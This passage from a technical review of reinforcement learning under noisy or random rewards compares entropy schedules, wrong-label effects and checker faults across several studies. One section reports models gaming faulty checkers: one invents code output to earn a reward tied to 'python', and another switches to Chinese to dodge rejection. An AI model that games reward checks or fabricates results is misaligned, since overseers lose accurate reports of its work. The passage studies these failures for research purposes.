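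Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains aren't specific to Qwen or caused by memorised test problems. The result extends the gains to a Llama model but can't rule out memorisation. Chen and colleagues describe Llama as uncontaminated in one place, but elsewhere report that this model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500. Training responses were also limited to 8,192 tokens. If the test used a similar limit, part of the gain could come from shorter responses that reach an answer within it.

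### Harder problems and stronger models

When Chen and colleagues replaced DeepScaleR with harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes and improved little. In one run with clipping, entropy fell while performance got worse. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others declined. Two stronger models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, improved steadily early in training on the same problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains even on the easier DeepScaleR set.

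Chen and colleagues explain the clipped runs by arguing that lower entropy helps if the model already gives most of its probability to correct responses, and otherwise hurts or does nothing. The same condition limits majority voting and entropy rewards. This explanation can't account for the unclipped gains, so they add a model of misdirected advantage, meant to show why stronger models benefit from random rewards.

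Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. With correct labels, subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and adding up the results for the correct rollouts gives $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Random rewards give a different total, and Chen and colleagues call the shortfall $\Delta$ the damage. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

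They conclude that damage shrinks as a model gets stronger. But the expected damage equals the total advantage that correct labels would have given correct rollouts, so random rewards give those rollouts no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formulas are also symmetric in the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. In a group of 16, the expected damage is 3 whether 12 rollouts are correct or 4, so a weak model should do as well as a strong one.

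The variance also explains less than they suggest. They observed that models starting near 70 per cent accuracy trained much more smoothly than models starting near 50 per cent. But in a group of 16, going from 8 correct rollouts to 11 lowers the standard deviation of the damage only from 1.00 to 0.93.

A further theorem distinguishes two kinds of group. In the first, more correct rollouts miss a reward than wrong rollouts receive one. In the second, the reverse is true. With 12 correct rollouts out of 16, the first kind occurs 96 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues take the rarity of misplaced rewards as a reason why strong models improve. But the average damage is 3 in both kinds, so the difference in frequency reflects only the number of correct rollouts. The model describes noise in the updates and does not explain why accuracy would rise.

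### Does falling entropy cause the gains?

The experiments pair falling and rising entropy with both good and bad results:

| Random-reward training | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepScaleR, clipped | Falls | About 70% on MATH-500 in successful runs; others fail |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepScaleR, unclipped | Rises | Often improves |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, past AIME problems, clipped | Falls | Wanders, with little improvement |
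| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, past AIME problems, unclipped | Rises | Improves in some runs, declines in others |
| Llama and OLMo, clipped | Falls in 1B models | Little gain or a loss in most larger models |

The evidence suggests that falling entropy is not the general cause of the gains. The strongest evidence comes from the unclipped DeepScaleR runs, which produced the gain while entropy rose. The Llama and OLMo comparison is weaker because it combines Park and colleagues' entropy measurements with Shao and colleagues' accuracy measurements on different models. Lower entropy could still contribute in clipped runs where the model's preferred answers are mostly right, but none of these studies isolates that contribution.

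The starting model's properties explain more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved under both entropy maximisation and entropy minimisation, probably has an easily corrected fault, such as repetition or poor formatting, or a useful behaviour that it shows inconsistently. This would explain why the gains depend so heavily on the model, but not why a random disturbance so often corrects the fault instead of making it worse. Testing that would require training with many seeds, with and without clipping, evaluating on new problems, and measuring the starting score properly.

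## Wrong labels: both directions tested under controlled noise

Unlike coin-flip rewards, wrong labels can push a model consistently towards false answers. In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on datasets with between 0 and 100 per cent wrong labels. At each noise level, they compared plain GRPO with three versions that added a term to lower entropy, raise it, or raise it first and then lower it.

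### Screenshots and pet breeds

Their main task was ScreenSpot, in which the model sees a screenshot and an instruction and must give the point to click. The reward is 1 if the point falls inside the target box. They trained on 500 examples and tested on 500 others. To make a wrong label, they placed a box of the same size elsewhere on the screen, where it did not overlap the correct one. The second task, Pets37, asks for the breed of a cat or dog and has four training images for each of 37 breeds. A wrong label is another breed chosen at random. The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with eight rollouts per example and an entropy weight of 0.01.

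Xu and colleagues argue that neither direction suits the whole of training when labels are wrong. Minimisation can make the model confident in a wrong label. It also makes the rollouts alike, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Maximisation keeps alternatives available, but it never encourages the model to settle on an answer. They therefore change the sign of the entropy term partway through. In the loss given earlier, $\lambda$ becomes a function of the training step $\tau$:

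$$\lambda(\tau) = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max} & \text{if } \tau \le \tau_{\text{switch}} \\ -\lambda_{\min} & \text{if } \tau > \tau_{\text{switch}} \end{cases}$$

Both constants are positive, so training first raises entropy and then lowers it. The ScreenSpot runs lasted 1,000 steps and switched at step 800. With every label wrong, token entropy rose to about four times its initial value before the switch, then fell to about a fifth of that peak by step 900, or roughly 80 per cent of its initial value. The second stage mostly reversed the first and left the model only slightly more certain than before training.

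### ScreenSpot with half the labels wrong

| Training, 50% wrong labels | ScreenSpot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 76.2 |
| Entropy lowered throughout | 77.4 |
| Entropy raised throughout | 77.8 |
| Raised, then lowered | 80.2 |
| Lowered, then raised | 76.8 |

The untrained model scored 70.6 per cent, and plain GRPO with correct labels reached 82.2. With 500 test items, a single score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The schedule's 4.0-point lead over plain GRPO is about 1.5 times the standard error of a difference between two independent scores. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because all the models answered the same items, but no measure of variation between training runs is given.

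The schedule beat plain GRPO at all seven noise levels. Its average score was 79.9 per cent, compared with 78.4 for maximisation and 77.0 for both minimisation and plain GRPO. Its advantage over maximisation came from runs with at least half the labels wrong. With 20 or 40 per cent wrong, maximisation was slightly ahead.

Another experiment suggests that the first stage of the schedule produces most of its gain. Xu and colleagues kept 500 correctly labelled examples and added between 50 and 250 wrong ones. Over the five datasets, plain GRPO averaged 78.8 per cent, minimisation 79.3, maximisation 81.3 and the schedule 81.6.

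The choice of step 800 also favours the schedule a little, because the main results use the switch point that scored best. At 50 per cent noise, switching at step 500, 700, 800 or 900 gave 79.6, 79.8, 80.2 and 79.0 per cent respectively. The choice mattered more with clean labels, where switching at step 500 gave 80.4 per cent, below plain GRPO, and switching at step 800 gave 83.6 per cent.

Reversing the order lowered accuracy by 5.6 points with all labels wrong, 3.4 with half wrong and 3.8 with none wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that early minimisation makes the model commit to noisy rewards too soon. But the order also determines how certain the model is at test time. If answers are sampled during testing, a model that finishes with maximisation will make more errors, even if its most likely answers are just as good. Testing both models with greedy decoding would distinguish between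 the two explanations.

They also tried opposite directions for correctly and wrongly labelled examples. When all or none of the labels are wrong, this is the same as using one direction throughout, so only the runs with half the labels wrong add new information. In those runs, raising entropy on the wrongly labelled examples and lowering it on the correctly labelled ones gave 78.0 per cent, and the opposite assignment gave 76.8 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

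With every label wrong, the model trained with the schedule still reached 75.8 per cent, 5.2 points above the untrained model. None of those labels marked the correct place to click, so the gain must come from something else, such as better formatting or more consistent use of abilities the model already had.

### Where the schedule fails

On Pets37, minimisation was the best method when every label was wrong, and plain GRPO was the best when none was:

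| Training | 100% wrong | 50% wrong | 0% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 54.7 | 68.5 | 70.7 |
| Entropy lowered | 59.3 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| Entropy raised | 51.0 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
| Raised, then lowered | 54.3 | 68.4 | 70.0 |

Xu and colleagues write that maximisation "excels" on clean Pets37, although it has the lowest score there. The official test split has about 3,700 images, so the standard error is about 0.8 points. The differences at 0 and 50 per cent noise are small relative to that error, but the 8.3-point difference between minimisation and maximisation at 100 per cent noise is far too large to come from the choice of test images.

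The schedule's effect also varied between models. These are ScreenSpot scores, with plain GRPO first and the schedule second:

| Model (untrained score) | 100% wrong | 50% wrong | 20% wrong | 0% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B (11.2) | 17.0 → 14.4 | 32.8 → 25.2 | 50.0 → 44.4 | 55.2 → 55.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (37.2) | 37.4 → 34.8 | 61.2 → 69.8 | 74.0 → 76.6 | 75.4 → 78.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B (48.6) | 49.2 → 50.2 | 56.8 → 59.2 | 63.2 → 69.8 | 66.8 → 69.8 |

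*From Exploration to Exploitation* claims in its conference abstract that the schedule consistently outperforms earlier approaches on three models, including Qwen2-VL-2B. But in the table, at 50 per cent noise, the schedule lowered that model's score by 7.6 points, almost as much as it raised the 7B model's.

Their explanation is that a weak model rarely finds the right answer, so raising entropy early amplifies its mistakes. The model's untrained score of 11.2 fits this, but two other results don't. When they repeated the test at 100 per cent noise with four rollouts, the schedule raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 12.4 to 13.8. In an object-detection task, where the same model also started from a low score, the schedule improved average precision from 15.9 to 19.5 with half the labels wrong, and maximisation alone did equally well.

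On MMBench-GUI L2, a benchmark newer than the main model's training data, the schedule's ranking depended on the training set. After training on ScreenSpot, the schedule scored highest both with clean labels (60.6 per cent) and with half the labels wrong (57.4). But when Xu and colleagues trained on MMBench-GUI L2 itself with half the labels wrong, the schedule scored 53.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 for plain GRPO, 54.6 for minimisation and 56.0 for maximisation. With clean labels, it tied with plain GRPO at 55.0, while the two fixed directions reached 57.6 and 58.0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checking errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) classify the method as dependent on the underlying model.

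### Why GRPO ignores some wrong labels

Plain GRPO kept much of its accuracy with half the labels wrong. One reason is that, as with the stored answer 40 on the primes problem, a wrong label has no effect on the correctness objective unless a rollout matches it. Consider a group of eight in which six rollouts give the right answer but the stored answer is wrong:

| Rollouts matching the wrong label | Advantage of matching rollouts | Advantage of the others |
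|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Two | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Xu and colleagues use the term "self-gating" for the protection that comes from all-zero rewards. But if two rollouts match a wrong label, the update strengthens those two wrong answers and penalises six right ones. Self-gating doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so it also removes a correctly labelled problem if no rollout solves it.

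An added entropy term still contributes a gradient when the advantages are zero. On Pets37 with every label wrong, a group in which no rollout matched the label therefore trained the model on entropy alone, since these runs had no KL penalty. Entropy minimisation ended at 59.3 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the untrained model's 59.2. Plain GRPO fell to 54.7, so some of its rollouts must have matched the wrong labels.

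### Whether diversity gives noise a foothold

More varied rollouts are more likely to include the wrong label. If each rollout matches it with probability $q$, the probability that at least one of eight matches is $1-(1-q)^8$. That is 0.8 per cent for $q = 0.001$, 7.7 per cent for $q = 0.01$ and 34 per cent for $q = 0.05$. If only one rollout matches, it gets the largest positive advantage, +2.65. Raising entropy could therefore turn a label that has no effect under GRPO into one that is strongly reinforced.

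This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' case for early maximisation. They value diversity because it creates reward differences within a group, but on a wrongly labelled problem those differences favour the wrong answer. In one example, they also say that minimisation's nearly identical rollouts let noisy rewards affect training unchecked. But rollouts with identical answers earn identical rewards and have zero advantages, so noise can have an effect only until all the answers agree.

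The large loss from maximisation on Pets37 fits the foothold argument. A model guessing uniformly among 37 breeds would produce at least one match to a given wrong label in 20 per cent of groups. On ScreenSpot, random clicks would hit a box covering 0.5 per cent of the screen in only 4 per cent of groups. The rarity of these matches might explain why maximisation beat plain GRPO on ScreenSpot even with every label wrong. Counting the matches under each method would test this.

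Diversity also makes a rollout more likely to match a correct label on a hard problem. Because it makes training more sensitive to both right and wrong labels, its net effect should depend on how many are right. On ScreenSpot, maximisation improved on plain GRPO by 0.8 points at 0 per cent noise and 2.6 at 100 per cent. Greater sensitivity to labels alone would have made the gain largest with clean labels, so some of the benefit there probably had nothing to do with the labels.

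### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simpler kind of noise, in which the checker errs at random. They describe the checker by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of right responses it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong responses it accepts. The difference is Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A right response earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$. Let $u$ be the probability of a wrong response and $\eta$ the step size. In their simplified model, $u$ then changes at the rate

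$$\dot u = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(u)}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

Wrong responses become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. At $J = 0$, which includes coin-flip rewards, their share does not change on average. A checker that flips 20 per cent of its verdicts has $J = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so learning is slower than with a perfect checker but moves toward the same end point. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and found that accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

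Two checkers with the same $J$ need not work equally well. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite from the same study, accuracy at $J = 0.3$ was 16.0 per cent when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 per cent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 per cent for a clean checker. The formula suggests that this is because false rejections leave a larger advantage gap. Suppose 80 per cent of responses are wrong. A checker that accepts 30 per cent of right responses and no wrong ones gives $\sigma = 0.24$, while one that accepts every right response and 70 per cent of wrong ones gives $\sigma = 0.43$, so the first produces a gap 1.8 times as large. The accuracy results also show that slower learning lowers accuracy when training stops after a fixed number of steps.

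### Errors that the model shares

A wrong label doesn't behave like random checking errors, because it always rejects the right answer to that problem. Its true-positive rate is zero, so $J$ for the problem is zero or negative. The eight rollouts on the primes problem, whose correct answer is 6, include six wrong ones, of which four answer 7, one answers 5 and one answers 8:

| Stored answer | Matching share of wrong rollouts | $J$ for this problem |
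|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 of 6 | −0.17 |
| 7 | 4 of 6 | −0.67 |

The most damaging wrong label is the model's most common wrong answer. Labels unrelated to the model's mistakes mostly resemble the first row. If half the problems have correct labels ($J = 1$) and half have wrong labels that match a tenth of wrong responses ($J = -0.1$), the average $J$ is 0.45. Because all the problems update the same parameters, the correct labels can then outweigh the wrong ones. This helps explain why plain GRPO tolerates wrong labels on ScreenSpot.

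The average $J$ doesn't always predict whether a model will learn. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the reward on a fixed share of problems. With 40 per cent reversed, the average $J$ is 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 without noise. With half reversed, $J$ is zero and the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, even though $J$ is higher there, at 0.4.

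In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested labels taken from the model's own mistakes. They started with supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that the Spurious Rewards team had used, and removed 16.4 per cent of them after finding that many were correct. After training on the remaining 12,769 problems, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than with a reward for format alone. The average training reward was 149 per cent higher than with correct labels, because the model already tended to give the stored answers. Entropy was 9 per cent lower, as the covariance formula predicts when training rewards likely responses.

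Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, which suggests that raising entropy might help. They partly tested that idea by training with half the labels wrong, using DAPO, whose higher upper clipping limit helps to preserve entropy, and four other variants of GRPO. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with clean labels. Keeping a correct answer available helps little if the wrong label causes it to be penalised whenever it appears.

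They also labelled every problem with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Few rollouts should match such a label, so most groups should have zero advantages, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The few matches may have determined what the model learned, because a single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87 and most other groups contribute nothing to offset it.

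A wrong majority answer is also an error the model itself makes. Gupta and Joshi note that at the start of one majority-vote run by Zuo and colleagues, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. This is possible because most wrong rollouts don't match a wrong majority, so they correctly earn 0. But mostly accurate rewards can still reinforce a mistake. If two of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and the other six give six different wrong answers, six rewards are right, but only the two rollouts that share a mistake get positive advantages. The sharpening theorem describes the result of repeating such updates.

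### Checkers with a consistent fault

A faulty checker can create a shared error even if every stored answer is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random checking errors from systematic ones, which depend on the problem and the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built specific faults into the checker:

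| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at a rate of 20 or 50% | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

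False rejections did less damage because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. False acceptances gave the model an easier way to get a reward. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every rollout received a reward of 1 by about step 50, so nearly all the advantages were zero. GRPO therefore stopped learning, through the same mechanism that protects it from unmatched wrong labels.

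To explain why two trigger words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues calculated the conditional advantage. If $S_t$ is the set of responses containing pattern $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage under a perfect checker, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Suppose two of eight responses are right, each with an advantage of +1.73, and the other six each have an advantage of −0.58. A pattern found in both right responses and one wrong one has $C = 0.96$, while a pattern found only in wrong ones has $C = -0.58$. The model usually wrote "Certainly" before sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and then invented the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3 per cent with "Certainly", 0.6 per cent with "python" and 85.6 per cent with a clean checker.

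Patterns with a negative conditional advantage also led to collapse if they were common at the start, but rare ones faded before they could do harm. An entropy bonus might be risky with such a checker, because it could make a rare harmful pattern common enough to be reinforced. Minimisation would instead concentrate the policy further on a harmful pattern that was already common. Both risks are predictions from the results, since Egashira and colleagues varied the checker and not the direction of entropy.

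A low initial error rate does not protect training from wrong labels. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct value halved the accepted range and reduced the checker's mistakes at the start, but produced worse results, especially for OLMo. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly removed the early plateaus, while preventing the collapse required one at every second step.

### Text-only reasoning

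Xu and colleagues tested all four methods in one text-only experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 500 GSM8K problems and evaluated it on 500 others. Before this training, the model scored 77.2 per cent.

| Training | 100% wrong | 50% wrong | 0% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 80.4 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| Entropy lowered | 80.4 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Entropy raised | 81.0 | 81.6 | 80.6 |
| Raised, then lowered | 80.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 |

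The schedule never scores highest in this table and scores lowest with clean labels, but the standard error is again about 1.8 points, so these results don't establish an order among the methods. Plain GRPO scored higher with every label wrong than with half of them wrong, which suggests that the labels had little influence on these scores.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, give a clearer picture of the noise itself. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with two kinds of wrong label. Inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to produce, while active ones were wrong answers taken from its own rollouts during training. Plain GRPO's average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, from a starting point of 24.8 per cent, were:

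| Share of wrong labels | Inactive (%) | Active (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive labels also reduce accuracy, because they leave fewer problems to learn from. But with 90 per cent inactive labels, the remaining 80 correct labels still raised the score by more than 11 points, whereas with 90 per cent active labels the score fell below its starting point. Yang and colleagues formally define an inactive label as one with zero probability. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the label appears in a group of rollouts, and raising entropy can make an inactive label active.

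Their study also tests a confidence penalty, which raises entropy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that this penalty has the same sign as the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning. With half the labels wrong, it improved the mathematics average from 35.5 to 36.6 per cent for active labels and from 36.1 to 38.1 per cent for inactive ones. On three tests outside mathematics, it gained 7.1 points with active labels and 1.2 with inactive ones. In this experiment, therefore, increasing diversity didn't make the noise more harmful.

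Minimising token entropy without labels reduced the mathematics average to 17.3 per cent, while majority voting without labels did much better, at 36.9 per cent. The entropy minimisation result isn't directly comparable with the confidence penalty result, because the penalty was added to a correctness reward and the minimisation replaced that reward. It does suggest that half-wrong labels are far more useful than an entropy reward without labels.

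Correcting the labels seems more promising than changing entropy. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled problems rises together early in training, before the wrongly labelled ones fall behind. After this early phase, their method replaces a label with the majority answer if that answer has stayed the same and its share of the rollouts is growing. With half the labels wrong, the method raised the average to 41.9 per cent for active labels and 44.9 per cent for inactive ones.

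The result for active labels depends heavily on the minimum rate at which the majority's share must grow. A threshold of 0.05 gave the 41.9 per cent, but thresholds of 0.025 and 0.075 gave 35.4 and 36.8 per cent, close to plain GRPO. A wrong majority that grows steadily could pass this test, so the method is least dependable on errors that the model shares with its labels. *DE-Venus* (2026), a later training framework, adopts the method but also requires the new answer to be more reliable than the existing label by a set margin.
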